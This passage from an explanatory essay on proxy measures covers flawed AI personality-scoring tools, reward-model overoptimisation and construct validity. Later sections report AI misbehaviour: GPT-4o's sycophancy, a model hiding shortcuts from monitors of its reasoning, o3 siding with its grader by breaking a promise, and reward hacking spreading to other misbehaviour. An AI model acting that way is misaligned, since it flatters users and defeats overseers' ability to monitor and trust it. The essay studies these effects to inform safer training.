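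Researchers dispute even the link between traits and job performance. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1965 review that found little evidence that personality tests predict performance, and several later surveys that had similar findings. The Big Five made such tests more acceptable to psychologists in the 1990s, but some still call their validity "disappointingly low".

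### Reliability and attenuation

Classical test theory gives reliability, the agreement between repeated measurements, an exact definition. A measured value X is a true score T plus a random error, and

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

where Var is the variance across people. This is the same ratio as k, the weight that the lender gave to a noisy credit score. If people take two equally good versions of a test with unrelated errors, the correlation between the two sets of results is equal to the reliability.

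Noise also hides real relationships. Random errors in X and Y leave their covariance unchanged on average but increase the spread of both, which lowers the correlation. This is called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose the true correlation between conscientiousness and job performance is 0.30. A questionnaire measures conscientiousness with a reliability of 0.81, and supervisors' ratings measure performance with a reliability of 0.49. The employer will observe a correlation of 0.30 × √(0.81 × 0.49) = 0.19 between the questionnaire scores and the ratings. If software with a reliability of 0.36 replaces the questionnaire, the observed correlation falls to 0.30 × √(0.36 × 0.49) = 0.13. The software's score accounts for 1.6% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 3.6% for the questionnaire.

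The calculation assumes that the software measures conscientiousness, only less precisely. High reliability wouldn't prove that, since shoe size can be measured very reliably but is useless as a measure of conscientiousness. Low reliability, however, is enough to rule a test out. Rhea and colleagues use a standard from a psychometrics textbook, which sets 0.90 as the minimum reliability for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as the desirable level.

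### The audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

Rhea and colleagues tested two products, Crystal and Humantic AI, that infer personality from résumés and social media profiles. Both give scores for Dominance, Influence, Steadiness and a fourth trait that Crystal calls Conscientiousness and Humantic AI calls Calculativeness. These traits come from DiSC, a test whose own website says it is "not recommended for pre-employment screening". Humantic AI also gives Big Five scores. The companies advertised accuracies of 80–100% and 80% without explaining how they had measured them.

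The researchers bought ordinary memberships and ran the audit from November 2020 to September 2021. They recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, who supplied résumés, LinkedIn profiles and, in some cases, Twitter accounts. For each test, the researchers scored two versions of every student's material that differed, as far as possible, in only one respect. They calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. The table gives the range across traits.

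| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82–0.92 | 0.98–1.00 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | not tested | 0.08–0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of a résumé | 0.23–0.53 | as low as 0.09 |
| Same résumé, scored a month later | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53–0.87 | 0.23–0.77 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.90 means that about one in seven pairs of applicants changes order between the two scorings. At a correlation of 0.23, more than two in five pairs change order, and with random scores one in two would.

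The file format test is the clearest because the words stay the same. For two students, Crystal's Steadiness score was about 30 for a plain-text résumé and about 60 for a PDF of the same résumé. For two others, the PDF score was about half the plain-text score.

Humantic AI's scores were sensitive to a LinkedIn address because the software imported information from LinkedIn and apparently ignored the résumé. It also stored the connection between the LinkedIn profile and any email address in the document, so a page containing only that email address later received the same personality score. In one case, it linked a student's profile to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference.

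Other rows are harder to interpret because a LinkedIn profile and a résumé contain different text, and students may have rewritten their profiles over the months. But both companies let employers compare applicants scored from different sources, which makes sense only if the source hardly matters. The students were also similar to one another, which lowers correlations because there are fewer real differences to detect. A more varied group would probably have produced higher correlations, although employers often choose among similar people. The products may have changed since 2021, so the audit is better evidence of what a buyer should check than of how the products perform now.

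### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

In 2021 the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from Retorio, a Munich start-up, that produced Big Five profiles from applicants' videos. The developers said it analysed voice, language, gestures and facial expressions. Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how the journalists made several hundred clips. An actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits, and video producers edited recordings of a diverse group of people to change one feature at a time.

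Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that the actress got a lower conscientiousness score with glasses and a much lower neuroticism score with a headscarf. Adding a bookshelf or a picture behind one man made him seem much more conscientious and less neurotic. Darkening the video of a Black woman lowered her agreeableness score and raised her neuroticism score. Changes to the sound had little effect.

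This was a journalistic demonstration, not a scientific study, and it can't show how often such details change the outcome for real applicants. The edited clips are strong evidence that the background affected the score, because the person, words and gestures were identical. The actress's clips are weaker evidence, because her performance would have varied slightly from one to the next.

Retorio replied that such factors also count in a normal job interview. That would be a reasonable defence if the software were meant to predict an interviewer's first impression, but not if it is meant to measure personality, because moving a bookshelf doesn't change how conscientious someone is.

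When MIT Technology Review tested another video product, myInterview, the personality profile changed when the applicant used a different language (cited in Drage and Mackereth, *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, 2022). HireVue, long the best-known seller of such tools, stopped analysing video after an external audit.

### Photographs and careers

The best evidence in favour of inferred traits comes from Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues' *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025). They applied a later version of Kachur and colleagues' model, trained on 128,453 people, to the LinkedIn photos of about 96,000 graduates of American MBA programmes, and compared the resulting "Photo Big 5" with the graduates' careers.

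Graduates in the top fifth for "desirable" traits inferred from their photos earned more in their first job than those in the bottom fifth, by 8.4% for men and 11.8% for women. After controls for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photo such as blur and smiling, the differences shrank to 4.3% and 4.7%. The traits also predicted how long people stayed in that job. They left most of the variation in careers unexplained, as do grades and school rank. In the latest version of the paper, Guenzel and colleagues (2026) also report that people earn more when their photo traits suit their occupation.

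These scores are much more stable than those in the audit. For graduates with a second photo in a school directory, taken eight years earlier on average, the two sets of scores agreed closely. But in the original validation, the photo scores correlated with people's own answers at only 0.14 to 0.36. Noise alone can't explain such low correlations. If the photo scores had a reliability of 0.9 and the questionnaire 0.8, correcting for attenuation would raise them to only 0.16 to 0.42. The software therefore measures something fairly consistent, but it is mostly not what the questionnaire measures.

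Guenzel and colleagues point out that ratings by peers, such as co-workers, also correlate at only 0.30 to 0.41 with self-reports, which is a good reason not to treat questionnaires as the truth. Still, a co-worker has seen whether someone finishes work on time, which a photograph doesn't show.

The pay data are also a proxy. The data company estimated pay from details such as job title, employer, location and seniority, so the study shows which jobs people got, not how well they did them. If employers prefer certain faces, a model can predict careers by detecting those faces.

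### Predicting an outcome without measuring the trait

A made-up example shows how this can happen. A business school has 100 graduates from rich families, who earn $160,000 on average, and 100 from poor families, who earn $140,000. Both groups are equally conscientious. Seventy of the rich graduates have straight teeth, compared with 30 of the poor ones, because braces are expensive. A program gives a high "conscientiousness" score to everyone with straight teeth.

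If pay depends only on family background, the high scorers earn (70 × 160,000 + 30 × 140,000)/100 = $154,000 on average and the low scorers earn $146,000. The score predicts a difference in pay of about 5% without measuring conscientiousness. The score would also be stable over the years, since teeth don't change much between photos. Guenzel and colleagues do not control for family wealth, although nothing shows that it explains their results. They list genes, hormones and other people's reactions to a face as possible links between faces and personality, and leave the mechanism to other researchers.

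*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* criticises Kachur and colleagues for treating their model's accuracy as proof that faces contain information about personality. Accuracy alone isn't enough to show this. Multiplying correlations gives a rough check on whether a score predicts pay only because it measures a trait. If it does, then, measurement error aside, the score's correlation with pay should equal its correlation with the trait times the trait's correlation with pay. If those two correlations were 0.25 and 0.20, the score's correlation with pay should be 0.05. If it were actually 0.15, something other than the trait would have to account for most of it.

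An employer can justify using a score, whatever its name, by testing it against the performance of its own staff in the same job and showing that it predicts who will do well. But the employer can't rely on decades of research about conscientiousness, because that research used other measurements. Calling the score "conscientiousness" makes it seem better supported than it is.

The score's name also affects how people judge its fairness. Many people who would accept a preference for conscientious applicants would object to a preference for applicants whose parents could pay for braces. Guenzel and colleagues say their research should not be read as support for screening people by their faces. They note that a company could program its software to select every ethnic group at the same rate and still reject people within each group for features they can hardly change. An applicant who had worked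 hard to become more organised might get no credit for it, because the change wouldn't show in her face.

Misnaming the score also makes explanations misleading. An employer who tells a rejected applicant that he lacks conscientiousness gives him a false reason, which he can't refute by showing that he always met his deadlines. The score may also stop working in a new setting. In a country where every child gets free braces, straight teeth would no longer predict pay, while a good questionnaire might still measure conscientiousness. The score could also stop working if applicants started editing their photos.

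### Language models as judges of personality

A language model can estimate personality traits from a text without special training. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which such estimates had correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 with self-reports. In one of these studies, the model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

Newer results conflict. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) introduced a benchmark based on 555 interviews about recent experiences, whose participants also filled in a ten-question personality test. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used 518 of these interviews in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*. When they simply asked GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, for scores, the results were weak and inconsistent. Training GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the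 interviews worked much better. In the better of two runs, its correlations with self-reports on the remaining interviews reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness.

Those high figures may not entirely reflect personality. The interviews came from five earlier studies of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, injured or traumatised adults, students and other adults, and each study had its own questions. If the groups differed in their average answers to the personality test, a model could score well by recognising which group a person belonged to. Correlations within each group would be more convincing. *From direct scoring to cue integration* notes more generally that a model can track personality labels without using the reasons a text is relevant to the trait.

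Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, reached a more favourable conclusion about models not trained for the task. Seven commercial models scored personality from people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. Their scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as established benchmarks, such as the agreement between self-reports and other people's ratings. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health.

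The average of the models' scores worked best, as one would expect if their errors partly cancel. If seven scores each had a reliability of 0.5 and their errors were unrelated, their average would have a reliability of 0.88. The actual gain is probably smaller, because models trained on similar texts are likely to share some mistakes.

These studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of text. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that writing tasks designed to bring out a particular trait gave more valid scores than general ones, because people wrote more that was relevant to the trait. Untrained language models did worst of the methods compared, though their scores still had some validity. Models trained to predict evaluations of the written answers had an average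 correlation of 0.83 with those evaluations. Models can therefore learn to closely reproduce a reader's judgement of a text, but that judgement is still a proxy for the writer's personality.

These results are a poor guide to résumés. A list of jobs and degrees contains much less information about a person than a diary does, applicants want to make a good impression, and another language model may have written the résumé.

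### The law on inferring emotions and traits

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 5 prohibited practices deployer guide*, the ban covers systems that use facial expressions or vocal patterns. Personality traits are not emotions, so software that reports only conscientiousness may fall outside the ban even if it analyses video of an applicant. The ban is more likely to apply to software that estimates how nervous an applicant is in order to score neuroticism.

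The Act also classifies recruitment software as high-risk, which brings stricter duties. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

If employers use AI to assess video interviews, Illinois requires them to explain what general types of characteristics it evaluates. An employer might comply by listing conscientiousness, even if the score depends on a bookshelf in the background. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but software that assigned personality scores at random could pass one.

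## Reward models in the training of chat assistants

The target when training a chat assistant is answers that are good for the people who read them. The usual proxy is the output of a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to grade another model's answers. An employer who scores applicants can only choose among the people who apply, but a company training an assistant can change the assistant itself until its answers score well. Training can use the reward model millions of times, so it puts far more optimisation pressure on the proxy than a hospital does when it picks patients from a list.

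### From human comparisons to a reward

Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text, and first train it to imitate good answers. Then they show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The reward model learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a number r, the reward, and a common formula turns two rewards into a prediction:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

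If A has a reward of 1.5 and B has 0.5, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If they mostly choose B, training lowers A's reward and raises B's. The predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change them.

The finished reward model can score new answers without human raters, and developers use it in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest reward, which leaves the assistant itself unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the assistant's answers in batches, and after each batch, training adjusts the assistant slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

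Training a chat assistant with a reward model involves two proxies. The raters' choices stand in for what is good for users, and the reward model's predictions stand in for the raters' choices. Either proxy can be inaccurate even when the other is accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* cites a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted those raters' choices perfectly would still have rewarded this behavior.

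### The best of a thousand answers

Write the reward as

proxy = target + error

and suppose first that the target and the error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best of 1,000 answers then has an expected proxy value of 4.6 but a target value of only 2.3, because half of the apparent quality is error. This is the same shrinkage that a lender should apply to a noisy credit score. The result is disappointing, but 2.3 is still much better than the average answer, and drawing more answers helps.

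Suppose the reward model's error is 0 for most answers but 100 for one in every thousand. Perhaps the raters never saw a confident answer with invented references, and the reward model scores such answers far too high.

| Answers to choose from | Normal error: proxy | Normal error: target | Rare large error: proxy | Rare large error: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 11.8 | 2.3 |
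| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 64.6 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 101.5 | 1.5 |

With 10 or 100 answers, the second reward model is better because it scores almost every answer exactly right. With 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the large error. That answer then wins however bad it is, so its target value is that of a random answer unless several answers have the error. In the other 37% of cases, the software picks the best answer, which has an expected target value of 3.2. The expected target value across both cases is 1.4.

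The second error's larger variance doesn't explain the difference. If the error were about 32 instead of 100, its variance would be 1, the same as the normal error's, and it would lead to exactly the same choices as an error of 100. The two proxies would also be equally correlated with the target across ordinary answers, so a developer who checked only the correlation could not tell them apart.

### Heavy tails, and weak, strong and benign effects

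The theory behind this concerns the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values thin out more slowly than in any exponential distribution, so that e^(tx) × P(error > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. A normal distribution is light-tailed, while a power law, in which P(error > x) is proportional to a power of x such as x^−2.5, is heavy-tailed.

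El-Mhamdi and Hoang model a proxy as a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 plus an independent error, and ask what happens to the candidates whose proxy exceeds a bar m as m rises. If the error is exponential, a candidate with target g passes a bar above 1 with probability e^−λ(m − g), where a larger λ means smaller errors. A candidate with target 1 is then e^λ times as likely to pass as one with target 0, whatever the value of m. With λ = 10, those who pass have an average target of 0.90 whether the bar is 2 or 200. Once the bar is above 1, raising it further doesn't change the average target of those who pass, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a weak Goodhart effect.

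With a power-law error, the chance of passing is proportional to (m − g)^−2.5 in a typical case. A perfect candidate is 5.7 times as likely to pass as a worthless one at a bar of 2, but only 2.5% more likely at a bar of 100. As the bar rises, the average target of the candidates who pass rises at first, then falls back towards 0.5 as they come to resemble a random sample. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong effect, because among the top candidates a higher proxy goes with a lower target. They derive a rough rule that selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the correlation between proxy and target is 0.99. This rule applies to power-law errors and would be much too pessimistic for normal ones.

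Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define the terms by what happens to the target. An effect is benign if the correlation between proxy and target vanishes among the top candidates but the target still approaches its maximum. It is weak if the target stays below its maximum, and strong if the target approaches its minimum. By these definitions the power-law example is only weak, because its average returns to 0.5 rather than 0. The following results apply when target and error are independent.

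| Tail of the target | Tail of the error | Effect of ever stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | Benign, if both are normal |
| Light | Heavy | Weak, and worse for heavier tails |
| Heavy | Light | None: the proxy stays informative |
| Heavy | Heavy | Depends on which tail is heavier |

These results describe the limit of many answers and can mislead anyone who uses fewer. The error of 100 in the second toy example is technically light-tailed, because no error exceeds 100. With enough answers, several are faulty and the best of them is selected, so the target recovers. But it takes more than 50,000 answers to do as well as with 100 answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar rise, fall and second rise in numerical calculations with another kind of error, though they warn that those calculations may be unreliable.

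Independence is also a strong assumption, because a reward model may make its largest mistakes on bad answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop it. If target and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the average target above a high bar m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the formula gives 0.5m, as in the first toy example. The assumption that the target varies more than the error matters. In an invented case with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m, so the target gets worse as the proxy improves. A developer could notice this early, though, because the proxy is negatively correlated with the target even among ordinary answers.

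A heavy-tailed error is more dangerous when it tends to be larger at low values of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which selection drives the target to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct one in which the target falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target.

### Curves of true and proxy reward

Measuring these effects in real assistants is expensive, because people have to judge the true quality of many thousands of answers. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by using a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised an assistant against each proxy and recorded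 the gold reward as training progressed.

They measured how far the assistant had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If P is the new model's distribution over answers and Q is the starting model's, then

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

If a model used to flatter in 10% of its answers and now flatters in 50%, and nothing else has changed, the KL divergence is 0.5 × log 5 + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) = 0.51. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

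With d as the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the later loss, and their values differ between methods. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, with a gold reward of 1.25. At 60,000 answers the gold reward has fallen to 1.16, while the proxy reward is still rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

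The first toy example shows that independent normal noise can't produce a peak. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which the assistant's answers move outside the range the reward model learned from.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger assistant gained less from the training because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at about the same KL. According to the formula, splitting the training into k rounds and collecting fresh comparisons before each one should also raise the final gold reward by βd log k, if α and β stay the same from round to round. The study did not test that assumption.

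The main weakness of these experiments is that they used another reward model as the "truth". The curves show what happens when one model imitates another imperfectly, but they don't include the ways raters misjudge what is good for users. The experiments also used models of the GPT-3 generation, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, although most researchers still picture the problem as a curve that rises and then falls.

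### When to stop

If the true reward rises and then falls, developers could stop optimizing at the peak. Gao and colleagues could find this peak because they had the gold reward at every step. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for a stopping rule that doesn't need the gold reward.

A geometric model represents each possible way of behaving as a point in a region with flat sides, and each reward as a direction in which to move. Suppose a hiker wants to go north (the true reward) but follows a compass (the proxy) that points 60° too far to the east. In the open field, each step takes her half a step north. Then she reaches a fence that runs south-east. Each step along it still takes her 0.26 of a step in the compass's direction, but also 0.71 of a step south. The true reward now falls because the fence has changed her direction, even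 though the proxy is no less accurate than before.

The stopping rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the target. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per step, which is 1 in the open field, falls below sin θ. For the hiker, sin 60° is 0.87 and the gain along the fence is 0.26, so she stops at the fence. If the fence had run due north, exactly where she wanted to go, the gain would have been 0.5 and she would still have stopped, because she knows how far off the compass could be but not in which direction.

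Karwowski and colleagues tested this in about 30,000 experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids in which an agent looks for an exit. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule. It never fell with the rule, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. That is a large loss for an assistant that would have been fine without the rule in most cases. The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than θ, and nobody knows the angle between a reward model and the good of its users.

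Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that developers of general-purpose AI can't locate in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful, and they call for a limit on optimisation. They seem right that developers can't locate this point for chat assistants. Their argument that a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default is harder to accept, because the true reward fell in only about a fifth of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. But those experiments used tiny, random environments, so they provide little evidence about assistants either way.

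Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more extreme version for very capable systems. Under their conditions, a system that optimises a fixed proxy for outcomes well enough ends in disaster, while one with limited abilities produces something valuable. The danger comes from competence, since a robot that acts at random only falls over. The result assumes that the proxy stays fixed, but developers can replace a reward model after bad results, as long as those results are visible and reversible.

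### Penalties for departing from the starting model

A more common precaution than stopping early is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. Training then looks for the model π that maximises

E[reward(π)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

where β sets the size of the penalty (and has nothing to do with the β in the curves above). The reward model learned from answers like those of the starting model, so it should be most accurate near them.

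*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model's answers have an error above t with probability 1/t². A new model could give answers with an error above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy reward would be at least 10 higher, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be only 0.08. If it instead gave an answer with an error above a million once in 100,000 cases, the proxy reward would still rise by 10, and the KL divergence would fall to 0.00015. The penalty would then be almost zero, and users would get the same quality as from the starting model.

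The same trick requires a large KL divergence when the error is light-tailed. If the probability of an error above t were e^−t, giving answers with an error above 1,000 in 1% of cases would require a KL divergence of about 9.9. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the target and error are both light-tailed and independent, and the target has no upper limit, developers can raise the target as far as they like by relaxing the KL penalty.

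They then examined two open reward models. The rewards for ordinary answers looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for unusual strings of text with extreme rewards, and found only small gains from strings that the starting model would almost never write. These results are reassuring for the models they tested, but one check with random text was ambiguous, and the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality. The theorem also shows only that bad solutions exist, not that training finds them. Capping the reward removes this danger, because no single answer can then outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

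Even in the light-tailed case, the penalty may do less than its users hope. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. For a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged. The researchers thought other training settings might give a different result.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

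On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behavior usually called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company saw by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

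OpenAI trains its assistants on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT-4o update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, the company said that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), an earlier statement copied on the company's forum, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

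Giving more weight to a useful signal can make training favor flattery, as in this invented example. A user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 from the feedback buttons, and a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the buttons 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. With equal weights, the flattering one wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The change in weights reverses which answer training favors, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

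Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the good results. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check because it measured nearly the same thing as the new training signal. People who enjoy flattery press thumbs-up during both training and the test. The college makes the same mistake when it trains its model on exam failure and then checks it against exam failure. The testers' unease was more informative about this fault because it came from a different source, even though it was vaguer than the A/B results.

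OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over it even when the A/B results are good. Its explanation of the sycophancy is plausible, but the company did not report what happened when it removed only the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

### Training on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The written reasoning is a proxy for how the model reached its answer, and it stays useful only as long as training doesn't reward or punish its content.

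To estimate what happens otherwise, Google analysed a small existing training run in which the training process had access to the model's reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while the use of words related to shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would therefore have seen an apparent improvement.

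If the signs in the solutions fairly measure the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start (11 silent and 89 discussed), there were 126 at the end (46 silent and 80 discussed). Silent shortcuts became four times as common, while discussed ones declined by only a tenth. Most of the 61% fall must then have had other causes, perhaps shorter mentions or less discussion of shortcuts that the model considered and rejected.

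In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the fall in mentions, although one pair of small runs can't give a reliable estimate of the effect's size. The mechanism is probably the causal variant of Goodhart's law. If a grader penalizes a model for shortcuts mentioned in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty just as well by leaving out the mention as by solving a hard problem properly, and leaving it out is easier.

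### Models that aim at the grader

So far, training has found errors in the proxy by trial and error, without the assistant needing to represent the grader. A capable model may also learn that a grader exists, work out what it rewards and aim for that, much like the borrowers who learn a lender's rule and change their phone use to suit it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that pursues the developers' aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

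To test whether a model was following its developers or seeking reward, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what it had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then got the same coding task, which they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that follows its developers should keep the promise more often when the documents say that the leadership values honesty, while a reward-seeking model should keep it more often when they say that the grader rewards honesty.

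They applied this to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

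The late version could keep a promise, since it did so 91% of the time when the documents said that honesty was rewarded. The tendency to side with the grader also grew during the run, on average, across 14 coding evaluations on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The increase varied between evaluations. In another experiment, the researchers compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with versions of it that others had already trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for those versions.

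The method has an advantage over asking the model or stating the grader's preference in the request, because models often recognise such questions as tests and respond accordingly. But the documents may have had side effects. Both early copies broke the promise far less often than the model had before reading them, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. The difference between two copies is therefore more reliable than either percentage alone. The results also don't show how the version of o3 that OpenAI released behaved after safety training.

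Reward-seeking would weaken the usual remedy for a bad proxy, which is to find cases where proxy and target differ and train on those. If a model predicts the corrected grader as well as it predicted the old one, it will score well on the new cases without any change in its goal. Misbehavior learned on one task may also spread to others. In an Anthropic experiment, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute report some of the same effect outside a company's own training system.

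The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models seem far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). That is an improvement for anyone who uses them to write code. It is weaker evidence about what the models aim at, because a reward-seeking model would also stop cheating once its graders became good at catching it.

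## How to test whether a score measures what it is meant to measure

The hospital software and the flattering version of GPT-4o both did well when checked against their own label or something close to it. Social scientists, who have long worked with constructs that nobody can observe, use a wider set of tests.

### Reliability and the seven aspects of validity

Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and treat reliability as a separate requirement. One of their examples is teacher effectiveness, which many American school districts measure by changes in pupils' test results. The table applies each test to such a score. The results for face, predictive and hypothesis validity are invented, and the others come from real cases.

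| Test | Question | Result that counts against the score |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Do repeated measurements agree if the construct hasn't changed? | A teacher with 26 years' experience gets 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Most of a district's award-winning teachers rank near the bottom |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | The score depends on test results alone |
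| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other, well-tested measures of the construct? | A teacher scores badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant validity | Does it track something it shouldn't? | Teachers score lower at schools with more poor or non-white pupils |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Former pupils of high scorers do no better in later courses |
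| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded ideas about the construct? | Teachers seem to learn nothing in their first five years |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the score? | Teachers drill pupils for the test |

Validity is a matter of degree, so no single result can establish it. Convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same thing, is especially hard to judge. A new measure that agrees perfectly with an old one is probably unnecessary, but disagreement raises doubts about the new measure, so its developer has to explain the differences. Agreement also proves little if both measures have the same fault. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes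 that never led to an arrest.

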